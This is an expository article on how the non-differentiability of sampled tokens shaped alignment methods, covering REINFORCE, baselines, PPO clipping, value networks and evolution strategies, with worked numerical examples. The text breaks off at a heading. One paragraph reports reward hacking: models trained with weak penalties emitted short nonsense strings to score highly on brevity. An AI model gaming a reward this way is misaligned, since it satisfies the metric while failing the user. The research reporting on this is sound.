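# How the non-differentiability of sampled text shaped the choice of alignment techniques

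## Why a gradient cannot pass through a sampled word

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model so that its answers suit the people who use it. Engineers train most neural networks roughly by scoring the output and using calculus to work out how each number inside the network must change to raise the score. This method fails when the output is a language model's finished answer, because the model draws the words at random from a fixed list, and a pick from a list has no useful derivative. Researchers have found several workarounds that differ a good deal in cost and reliability, and these differences help explain which alignment methods came into wide use.

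### From logits to text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. Given the context "So long and thanks for", the model in its example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and smaller probabilities to words such as "your".

Strictly, the model works with tokens. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which runs to 50,257 entries in the version of OpenAI's GPT-2 that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). For every token $i$ in the vocabulary the network computes a raw number, the logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

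$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Some systems first divide the logits by a "temperature"; a value below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely candidates. Every step up to this point is differentiable, so a slight change in the network's internal numbers makes a slight change in the logits, and therefore in the probabilities.

To generate text, a program must use the probabilities to pick one token. It can give each token a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and take the token whose stretch contains that number. In the example, "all" occupies the line from 0 to 0.44 and "the" from 0.44 to 0.77, so a draw of 0.5 yields "the". The program appends that token to the context, runs the network again, and repeats until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,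 each conditional on everything before it.

Two useful terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own actions. The policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. A rollout is a complete answer that the policy generates during training.

### Training on text that already exists

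The $\theta$ in that symbol stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers of the network. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Developers set the weights by gradient descent. They choose a loss, a number that is low when the model does well, and compute its gradient, the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight. Then they move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, applies the chain rule step by step from the loss back to the weights. According to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015), backpropagation suffices by itself only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the weights.

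Pretraining, the first and largest stage, meets that condition. The model receives real text, mostly from the web, and must predict each token from the ones before it. The loss for a text $s$ is

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Suppose the training text continues with "all", to which the model assigned a probability of 0.44. The loss at that position is $-\ln 0.44$, or about 0.82. If the probability rose to 0.45, the loss would fall to about 0.80. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of "all" is $0.44 - 1 = -0.56$, and the chain rule can be applied from there back through the whole network. No token is sampled in this calculation, because the training text supplies both the target and the context for the next prediction, whatever the model itself would have produced.

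Supervised fine-tuning, the usual next stage, uses the same loss to train the model to predict good answers, often written by people, to a collection of prompts. It avoids the problem for the same reason.

### Scoring what the model produces

Demonstrations have limits, however. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that good ones are expensive to collect, that qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer to imitate, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So developers let the model answer, score the result, and try to raise the average score. The usual objective is

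$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward: the score $r$ averaged over prompts from a dataset $D$ and over the answers the policy would give to them. The second is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a copy of the model as it stood before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price. In practice each answer receives the modified reward

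$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

so an answer that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference model costs $0.69\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the charge. It keeps some randomness in the policy, and it holds the policy within the range of text on which the scores mean anything. In their style experiments it also did part of the work of defining the task, since the labellers judged style and the penalty kept the text coherent. The penalty is no law of nature. Lambert (2026), in a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many developers who train models to reason on problems with checkable answers have switched it off.

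Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of pursuing this objective. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors to write demonstration answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked the models' alternative answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a neural network that gives an answer a single score. This step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical assumption that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores; a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. Finally, the team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning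 algorithm, to train the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly. This stage used 31,000 further prompts and no human labels. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The expression $y \sim \pi_\theta$ under the expectation sign distinguishes this last step from everything before it. The answers must come from the current policy, and each update changes what that policy would answer. Learning from text that the current model has just produced is called on-policy, while learning from a fixed dataset, as in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, is called offline. Ziegler and colleagues used "offline" more narrowly, for a reward model trained only on comparisons of the original model's answers; their policy learned from its own fresh rollouts in both cases. For summaries of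 Reddit posts, labellers 71% of the time preferred the policy whose reward model had kept receiving new comparisons. For the simpler style tasks, the fresh data made little difference.

### One token and one random number

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that the KL-penalised objective "is not differentiable" because language is discrete. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) repeats the statement and adds that this "prohibits supervised training". This wording is common in the field but imprecise. A very small example shows what goes wrong.

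Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The policy gives A a probability of 0.60, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. The program draws a random number and picks A if the number is below the probability of A. If the number is 0.5, the program picks A and the reward is 1.

If the probability rises to 0.61 and the random number stays at 0.5, the token is still A and the reward is still 1. Other small changes don't affect the reward either, so the derivative of the sampled reward is exactly zero. The reward changes only at a probability of 0.5, where the token flips, so the reward jumps and has no derivative there.

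The expected reward, averaged over all possible random numbers, does change with the probability of A. It is 0.60 when the probability is 0.60 and 0.61 when the probability is 0.61, so its derivative is 1. The extra 0.01 comes from the draws between 0.60 and 0.61, one in a hundred, which used to produce B and now produce A. The draw of 0.5 produces A in both cases, so its derivative is zero. Averaging the derivatives from a thousand other draws still gives zero, because each of them is zero.

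Schulman and colleagues state the general rule that one may differentiate first and average afterwards only if the reward is a continuous function of the weights for every fixed value of the random number. Picking a token breaks this rule because it is a step function.

The expected reward is differentiable with respect to the logits, even though the sampled word is not. In the two-token case, the probability of A depends on the gap between the two logits, and the derivative of the expected reward with respect to that gap is $0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.24$. Without this gradient, PPO would have nothing to estimate. "Prohibits" is also too strong, since Rafailov and colleagues themselves pursue the same objective with a classification loss on stored pairs of answers.

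### Estimating the gradient from samples

Computing the expectation in full is easy with two tokens but infeasible with real text. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy added only 24 tokens to a passage, but a vocabulary of 50,257 allows more than $10^{112}$ continuations of that length. Developers therefore have to estimate the gradient from a few rollouts, and the estimate can go wrong in two ways.

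The bias of an estimator is the gap between its average over many repetitions and the true value, and its variance measures how widely its individual values scatter. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) explain in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* why both matter for training. Unbiased gradient estimates guarantee that optimisation converges under suitable conditions, and low-variance estimates allow larger steps, so training needs fewer steps. Their survey covers only continuous distributions, but both definitions also apply to tokens.

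Differentiating through the sampled token, as in the example, always gives a gradient of zero. This estimator has no variance, but it is useless because its bias is as large as the true gradient. The score-function estimator (REINFORCE) needs only the reward's value. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) describes it as unbiased under fairly general conditions but liable to high variance. Continuous approximations such as Gumbel-softmax replace the sampled token with a differentiable blend, which generally introduces some bias.

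### Three breaks in the chain

The chain rule can fail at three places between the judgement of an answer and the weights, and sampling is one of them. Discussions of alignment often conflate the three, which the stochastic computation graphs of Schulman and colleagues distinguish. Each graph has input nodes, whose values come from outside; deterministic nodes, which are fixed functions of whatever feeds into them; and stochastic nodes, whose values are random draws.

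In the pretraining graph, the weights and the text are both inputs, and every node between the weights and the loss is deterministic. The alignment training graph begins the same way, with the weights and prompt leading to logits and probabilities. But the first token is a stochastic node, because it is sampled from those probabilities. It feeds into the probabilities for the second token, which is also sampled, and this repeats until the answer ends and the graph reaches the reward.

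Every route from the weights to the score $r(x,y)$ therefore passes through the sampled tokens, which block the gradient. The KL penalty, like the reward, has to act through the choice of answers. Its term $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ also depends on the weights directly, even when the answer $y$ is fixed, but the gradient of that term is exactly zero when averaged over the policy's own answers, because the probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1.

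Human judgment also blocks the gradient, but for a different reason and later in the computation graph. A person reads the finished answers and picks a favourite. No formula connects the words to that choice, so there is no derivative to compute. The gradient would still stop here if the model produced something continuous, such as a sound wave.

The grader may also be a program. Ziegler and colleagues list earlier work that used BLEU and ROUGE, formulas that score a translation or summary by counting the words and phrases it shares with a reference text. Other programs check the final answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests. Their output changes in steps, such as from fail to pass, so it provides no useful gradient. A language model grader that writes an assessment before giving its verdict adds more stochastic nodes after the answer, because the assessment also consists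 of sampled tokens.

Replacing the human judge with a neural reward model makes the score differentiable, but the gradient still cannot reach the model that wrote the answer. The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Gradients of that number can be computed back through the reward model to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token of the answer. They cannot go further because each embedding was looked up in a table for a token that had been randomly sampled.

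RLHF can use a reward that isn't differentiable, so it doesn't need a reward model just to have something to differentiate. Schulman and colleagues show that whatever follows a stochastic node can even be discontinuous, provided the estimator uses only the values of the reward. RLHF uses a reward model because training requires scores for far more samples than people could realistically label. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million rollouts, but had only 5,000 human labels for the style tasks and 60,000 for summaries.

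One of their experiments isolates the break caused by sampling. To test the method under controlled conditions, they replaced the human with a known reward, a neural network that classified text as positive or negative in sentiment. They trained one set of policies directly on that network's scores and another on reward models that had learned from a limited number of simulated comparisons. Between 20,000 and 60,000 comparisons were enough to come close to the direct result. The direct runs had no human judge or step-like program, and the network had derivatives at every layer, so the sampled tokens were the only break left in the chain. The team still used PPO, which uses the scores but not the network's derivatives. This choice does not prove that nothing else would have worked, since the aim was to test a reinforcement learning method.

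## Learning from scores alone: the score-function estimator and its variance

PPO can train a policy on scores without their derivatives because an identity from calculus turns the gradient of the expected reward into an average over sampled answers. A program can estimate that average by generating some answers and scoring them. Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, an algorithm based on this identity, in 1992. PPO and most of its rivals build on REINFORCE.

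### Deriving the estimator

For a single prompt $x$, the expected reward is a sum over every possible answer:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The weights $\theta$ affect only the probabilities, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This formula is exact, but nobody can add up $10^{112}$ terms. Sampling doesn't help yet either. An average over sampled answers weights each answer by its probability, whereas this formula weights each answer by the gradient of its probability. The derivative of a logarithm fixes the mismatch. By the chain rule,

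$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}, \quad\text{so}\quad \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Substituting this into the sum puts the probability back in front:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

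Lambert derives the same result for sequential decisions in general, where the environment may add its own randomness. The environment's terms have zero gradient because they don't depend on the policy's weights. Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ the score function, so the estimator is also called the score-function estimator. This "score" is unrelated to the reward.

To use the formula, a program samples an answer, obtains its reward, computes the gradient of the answer's log-probability and multiplies that gradient by the reward. In the earlier example, token A had a probability of 0.60 and a reward of 1, and token B had a reward of 0. The estimate with respect to A's logit is 0.40 when the program draws A and zero when it draws B, so it averages 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, which is the true gradient.

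The derivation never differentiates the reward, so the scores can come from any source, including human judges and pass-or-fail tests. It does assume that the reward for a given answer doesn't depend directly on the policy's weights; the KL penalty does depend on them, but this is harmless.

REINFORCE still uses backpropagation. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and each of those is a differentiable function of the weights once the tokens are fixed. Suppose the program samples "all" at a position where the model gave it a probability of 0.44. The derivative of its log-probability with respect to its logit is 0.56, the same size as in pretraining, and REINFORCE multiplies this by the reward. In effect, the method is supervised learning on the model's own text, with each answer weighted by its reward.

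### Subtracting a baseline

The estimator is correct on average, but an estimate from a single sample can be far from the true gradient. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.8 and a reward of 11, and token B has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 10. The true gradient with respect to A's logit is $0.8 \times 0.2 \times (11 - 10) = 0.16$, a small push towards A.

The derivative of the log-probability is 0.2 when the program draws A and $-0.8$ when it draws B. A single draw therefore gives a gradient estimate of $11 \times 0.2 = 2.2$ for A or $10 \times (-0.8) = -8$ for B. The expected value of the estimate equals the true gradient, $0.8 \times 2.2 - 0.2 \times 8 = 0.16$, but its variance is about 16.6. The program would have to average about 650 draws to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient.

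Almost all of this noise comes from the 10 points that both tokens receive, which carry no information about which is better. Subtracting a constant $b$, the baseline, from the reward removes most of it. This doesn't change the average gradient, because the subtracted part averages to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

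The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The same proof works when $b$ depends on the prompt, or on the text before a given token, as long as it doesn't depend on the token whose log-probability it multiplies. For the two-token example, three choices of baseline give:

| Baseline | Estimate after drawing A | Estimate after drawing B | Average | Variance |
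|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | −8.0 | 0.16 | 16.6 |
| 10.8, the mean reward | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.058 |
| 10.2, the best constant | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

With the mean reward as baseline, two or three draws give an estimate as precise as 650 draws without a baseline. The best constant baseline is a weighted mean of the rewards, with each reward weighted by the squared derivative of its token's log-probability. Token B has the larger derivative, so the best baseline lies closer to B's reward. This baseline reduces the variance to exactly zero only because the example has one logit and two outcomes.

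Baselines were part of the method from the start. As Lambert explains, REINFORCE is an acronym for Williams's update rule, in which "offset reinforcement" is the reward minus a baseline, "nonnegative factor" is the step size, and "characteristic eligibility" is the gradient of the log-probability. The reward minus the baseline is now usually called the advantage.

With real prompts the mean reward is unknown and differs from prompt to prompt, since some questions are harder than others. One solution is to train a second network to predict it, as PPO usually does. A cheaper one, which Wouter Kool and colleagues set out in 2019, is to sample $K$ answers to the same prompt and use the average reward of the other $K - 1$ as the baseline for each:

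$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i \neq k} r_i = \frac{K}{K-1}\Big(r_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i\Big)$$

Suppose two of four answers pass a test and receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. A passing answer has a baseline of 1/3, the mean reward of the other three, and an advantage of 2/3. A failing answer has an advantage of −2/3. Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, so the estimate stays unbiased. Including it would do little harm because, with $K$ answers, it would multiply the average gradient by $(K-1)/K$ without changing its direction.

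The leave-one-out baseline reduces variance even with only two answers per prompt. In the example with rewards of 11 and 10, averaging two draws gives a variance of 8.3 without a baseline and 0.054 with the leave-one-out baseline. The drawback is that a prompt contributes nothing to the gradient when all its answers get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero.

### One score for a long answer

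An answer of several hundred tokens usually gets a single score at the end. The estimator multiplies that score by the sum of the log-probability gradients of all the tokens, so every token receives the same advantage, however much it affected the outcome.

Suppose that, in the two-token example, 100 more tokens follow the choice between A and B. Each is also a choice between two options with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but none affects the reward. Suppose also that a single weight raises the logit of the likelier option at every position. The true gradient for that weight is still 0.16, but with the mean reward as baseline, each irrelevant token adds 0.0256 to the variance, which grows from 0.058 to about 2.6. Reducing the noise to the size of the gradient now takes about 102 sampled answers instead of about 2, or one more for every irrelevant token.

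The extra tokens also change the best baseline. The value of 10.2, which was perfect for a single token, now gives a variance of 8.3, and the best constant is 10.79, almost exactly the mean reward. Lambert lists the advantage as having the lowest possible theoretical variance if it is computed accurately. This is a good approximation for long answers, though it is not strictly true for a single token.

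In a game that awards points throughout, an algorithm can judge a move without counting the points that came before it, since the move can't have caused them. This lowers the variance with no extra computation. When a text receives only a single score at the end, there are no earlier points to ignore. Pass-or-fail scores increase the variance further because they differ more from answer to answer than scores that cluster around an average. Developers can reduce the variance by generating more answers per prompt, training a network to predict the reward from each position, or collecting feedback on parts of the answer, but each option requires extra computation or labeling.

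### Translation and summarization before 2020

The first serious attempts to train text generators this way came from researchers in translation and summarization, who already had automatic scores. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) criticized ordinary training on two grounds. First, a model that sees only human-written context during training isn't trained to continue from its own mistakes, a problem they called exposure bias. Second, the training loss is computed one word at a time, although researchers evaluated the finished output with BLEU or ROUGE.

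REINFORCE addresses both problems, but the team at Facebook AI Research never got it to converge in a reasonable time when training started from random weights. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a random policy almost never produces a sentence that scores well, so there is almost nothing to reinforce.

Their remedy, MIXER, began with ordinary training on human-written text, which narrows a good model's effective choice at each position from about 10,000 words to about 50. MIXER then applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extended it backwards to cover the whole sentence. The baseline was the reward predicted at each position by a small linear model.

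MIXER raised the ROUGE score for summaries from 13.01 to 16.22, and the BLEU score for German–English translation from 17.74 to 20.73. Not all of the gain in translation came from the reward, since a method that mixed the model's own words into the training context, without reinforcement learning, reached 20.12. The team also tried a differentiable alternative that fed a weighted blend of the most likely words into the next step. It barely improved on ordinary training in translation and did slightly worse in summarization. Because this alternative still used the word-by-word loss, the comparison is weak evidence about gradients of the score itself.

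Training on ROUGE lowered the BLEU score of the summaries from 8.16 to 5.80, while training on BLEU raised it to 9.32. This was an early example of a lasting problem: the method improved the metric it was trained on, at some expense to another measure of summary quality.

Later work found the gains unreliable. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, described the training as unstable, but they reached a state-of-the-art result in Chinese–English translation after systematically comparing baselines and other design choices. A survey, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), concluded that strong recent systems were difficult to improve with reinforcement learning, and noted that one earlier team's BLEU gains did not appear in human evaluation.

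Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) raised the sharpest doubts in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German–English system with REINFORCE and a reward based on BLEU, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every word, good or bad, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

A constant reward can still change the model, even though the baseline proof shows that its average gradient is zero, because the individual updates are not zero. In the two-token example, a constant reward of 1 raises the logit of A by 0.2 four times in five and lowers it by 0.8 once in five, so a short run of updates will usually make the more likely token even more likely. Choshen and colleagues called this the peakiness effect and suspected that it accounted for at least part of the improvements that others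 had credited to the reward.

They also simulated how well REINFORCE can raise the probability of a correct word that the model initially ranks too low. They took starting probabilities from a trained translation model, then gave one token a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens a reward of 1, and the rest a reward of 0. Within 100,000 steps, the best token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly moved even after a million steps, because a policy learns only from the tokens it samples and it rarely samples those with low probability. In the real system, the correct word was outside the model's top three in about half of the cases where its first choice was wrong.

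Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, answered that the earlier test had left the model little to learn. When they trained a system further on data it had already seen, the gains were indeed small, at most about one BLEU point. They then took a system trained on one kind of text and used rewards to adapt it to another, without showing it the reference translations:

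| Training after the move to new text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 19.74 |
| Constant reward | 19.74 |
| REINFORCE | 22.34 |
| REINFORCE with average-reward baseline | 24.31 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 26.98 |
| Supervised training on the references | 28.25 |

Here the constant reward produced no gain, and adding a baseline raised the gain from 2.6 points to 4.6. The best of the reward-based methods was minimum risk training, which compares several sampled translations of the same sentence and rescales their probabilities. It did best even though Choshen and colleagues had proved that it is biased and need not converge to the highest expected reward. Comparing several samples has much the same effect as a baseline, so lower variance may have outweighed the bias.

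The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. REINFORCE can strengthen good answers that the policy already produces occasionally, if the reward carries information the model doesn't have yet, but it is very poor at discovering answers the policy almost never gives. Kiegeland and Kreutzer note that all their reward-based methods would fail from a random start. The estimator therefore needed a good pretrained model, and the models of 2015 were tiny. The summarizer of Ranzato and colleagues, for example, had a single layer of 128 hidden units.

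### Noise on the weights instead of the tokens

Choshen and colleagues suggested, among other remedies, adding random noise to the model's weights rather than to its choice of words. Evolution strategies, an older family of methods, take this approach and apply the same estimator to the noise in the weights.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, present the connection in general form. Instead of drawing tokens from the policy, the program draws a whole set of weights from a bell curve centred on the current ones. It adds $\sigma\varepsilon$ to the weights $\theta$, where $\varepsilon$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The score function of this distribution is simply $\varepsilon/\sigma$, so the REINFORCE formula becomes

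$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\, \varepsilon\big]$$

The program adds random noise to the model's weights, runs the model on some prompts, records the reward, and repeats this with fresh noise. It then moves the weights towards the perturbations that scored well. This requires no backpropagation, because the formula does not use the derivative of a log-probability through the network. The program only runs the model, which saves a good deal of memory.

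Answers don't have to be sampled in this scheme, since a perturbed model can always pick its most probable token. Its reward is then a step function of the weights, which stays flat until some token changes. Averaging over the noise in the weights smooths out the steps, just as averaging over draws did in the two-token example. The estimator follows the gradient of this smoothed reward, which is not quite the gradient for the unperturbed model.

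Perturbing the weights is attractive because a long answer then depends on one draw of noise rather than hundreds, so irrelevant tokens no longer add to the variance. However, the variance now grows with the number of weights. If the reward responded linearly to small changes in the weights, an estimate from 30 perturbations of a 7-billion-weight model would be almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine of about 0.00007. Researchers therefore long assumed that the method could not work on large models. Earlier applications had used 10,000 or more perturbations on networks of a few million weights.

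In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) nevertheless adjusted all the weights of seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, using a population of only 30 perturbed models per update. To save memory, they stored the random seed of each perturbation and regenerated the noise when they needed it. They also subtracted the population's mean reward from each reward as a baseline, then divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

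The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as $100 \times (6 + 3) + 50 = 950$. The training set had 200 puzzles and the test set had 2,000. The baselines were PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a simpler successor to PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. All methods evaluated the same total number of training samples. Averaged over the seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better version of GRPO. On the smallest model, evolution strategies reached 14.4% accuracy, while PPO and GRPO stayed at or below 0.5%.

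A second experiment rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for giving short answers. GRPO with little or no KL penalty sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, which earned high reward without answering the question. Evolution strategies did not produce such strings, even without a penalty, and their results varied much less between runs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that exploiting flaws in the reward is harder when training optimizes a whole population of perturbed models instead of a single policy. This would matter for alignment if it held generally, but the experiment used two training prompts and eight test prompts.

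The comparison with GRPO has not held up well. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolution code against a different implementation of GRPO, and GRPO scored higher in seven of eight pairings of model and task. On Countdown with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the two teams report similar accuracy for evolution strategies (16.8% and 15.2%) but very different accuracy for GRPO (14.5% at best in the first paper and 37.6% in the second). The teams measured accuracy somewhat differently, but the most likely explanation is that the original GRPO runs were weak.

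Abdi and colleagues also found that as they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell by about 10% from its best value and kept falling after the Countdown score had levelled off. GRPO caused no such decline. After 500 updates, the evolved weights had moved about a thousand times as far from their starting point as the GRPO weights. This would be expected from an estimate that is nearly all noise, because most of each step goes in directions unrelated to the reward.

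Researchers disagree about whether the drift causes the forgetting. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that a small share of larger weight changes accounted for the gains on the task, and that most of the rest had little effect of any kind. They also found that the models largely kept their other abilities with suitable training settings. They attributed the earlier forgetting to overfitting on very small training sets, and 200 puzzles is a small set.

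Their own comparison gave each method the same amount of computation. GRPO produced the larger average gain when a model had one attempt at a problem, but evolution strategies did better when a model had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one to succeed. In the easier of two settings, models trained with GRPO did worse than before training at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. This resembles the narrowing that Choshen and colleagues had seen in translation, though in models thousands of times larger than the early summarizers.

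Some researchers have turned to evolution strategies because of what the reward measures. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to train a model whose reward depends on two separate outputs, its answers to a question and to a further question about what it knows. The paper's stated reason is that standard backpropagation cannot compute a gradient across the two. That is true of differentiating a loss on each example separately, but REINFORCE could also handle this reward by treating the two outputs as one sample and adding their log-probabilities.

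Speed was the other obstacle, since every perturbed model needs its own noise. Sarkar and colleagues developed EGGROLL, which replaces the full noise matrix for each layer with the product of two thin ones. This lets a processor run many perturbed models at once, and it made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. EGGROLL was competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. They also trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576, using only 8-bit integers, a format that makes ordinary backpropagation awkward.

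EGGROLL tests each perturbation twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted, and compares the two rewards. Kaya and Hashemi (*EGGROLL, Unrolled*, 2026) dropped the second test and used a leave-one-out estimator instead. Given the same running time, this version did better in 11 of 14 settings and was not significantly worse in any, with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

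## PPO and its simpler successors: stability and cost

Evolution strategies remain unusual. Most developers kept the score-function estimator on tokens and tried to make it stable and computationally practical, and for several years they usually chose PPO. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published PPO in 2017, before anyone used it to align language models. Wolfe recounts in *REINFORCE*, an overview for practitioners, that researchers at the time were training networks from scratch to move simulated robots or play Atari games. Such a network starts out acting at random and learns from data generated by its own behaviour, so one bad update can spoil much of the later training. Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to language models in 2019, and according to Liu and colleagues it became one of the most widely adopted algorithms in RLHF.

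### The parts of PPO

PPO adds a probability ratio, a clipping rule and a value network to REINFORCE.

The ratio lets developers use each batch of answers more than once. Strictly, REINFORCE needs answers from the current policy, so a batch is good for a single update. Generating text is slow, and developers would rather take several steps per batch, but after the first step the answers come from a slightly outdated policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO corrects for this by importance sampling, which weights each token by how much more or less likely it has become:

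$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A token whose probability has risen from 0.40 to 0.44 gets a weight of 1.1. This weighting becomes unreliable as the two policies diverge, because a few tokens with very large ratios can dominate the update.

Clipping addresses that danger. For each token with advantage $A_t$, PPO maximizes

$$L_t = \begin{cases} A_t \cdot \min(\rho_t,\, 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t \ge 0 \\ A_t \cdot \max(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

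where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. If a token did better than expected, the gradient raises its probability until the ratio reaches 1.2. Beyond that point the expression is flat, and the token has no further effect until the next batch. For a token that did worse than expected, the expression goes flat below 0.8. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the expression still has a gradient, so later steps can undo the mistake. At the first step on each batch every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping does nothing.

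The value network deals with the variance that comes from having one score for a long answer. It is usually another copy of the language model with a single number as its output, and it predicts from each position the reward that the answer will eventually get. PPO uses the predictions $V_t$ to compute a separate advantage for every token, by a formula called generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

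$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward received at token $t$, which is zero until the end if one ignores the KL penalty, and $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose an answer has three tokens and earns a reward of 1:

| Token | Prediction before it | Prediction or reward after it | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
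|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With $\lambda = 0$, each token gets credit only for the change in the value network's prediction immediately after it. This excludes noise from later tokens, but any error in the predictions biases the gradient. With $\lambda = 1$, each token gets credit for the final reward minus the prediction before it. The value network is then only a baseline, so its errors can't bias the gradient. According to Lambert, 0.95 is a common default for language models.

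### What PPO costs in memory

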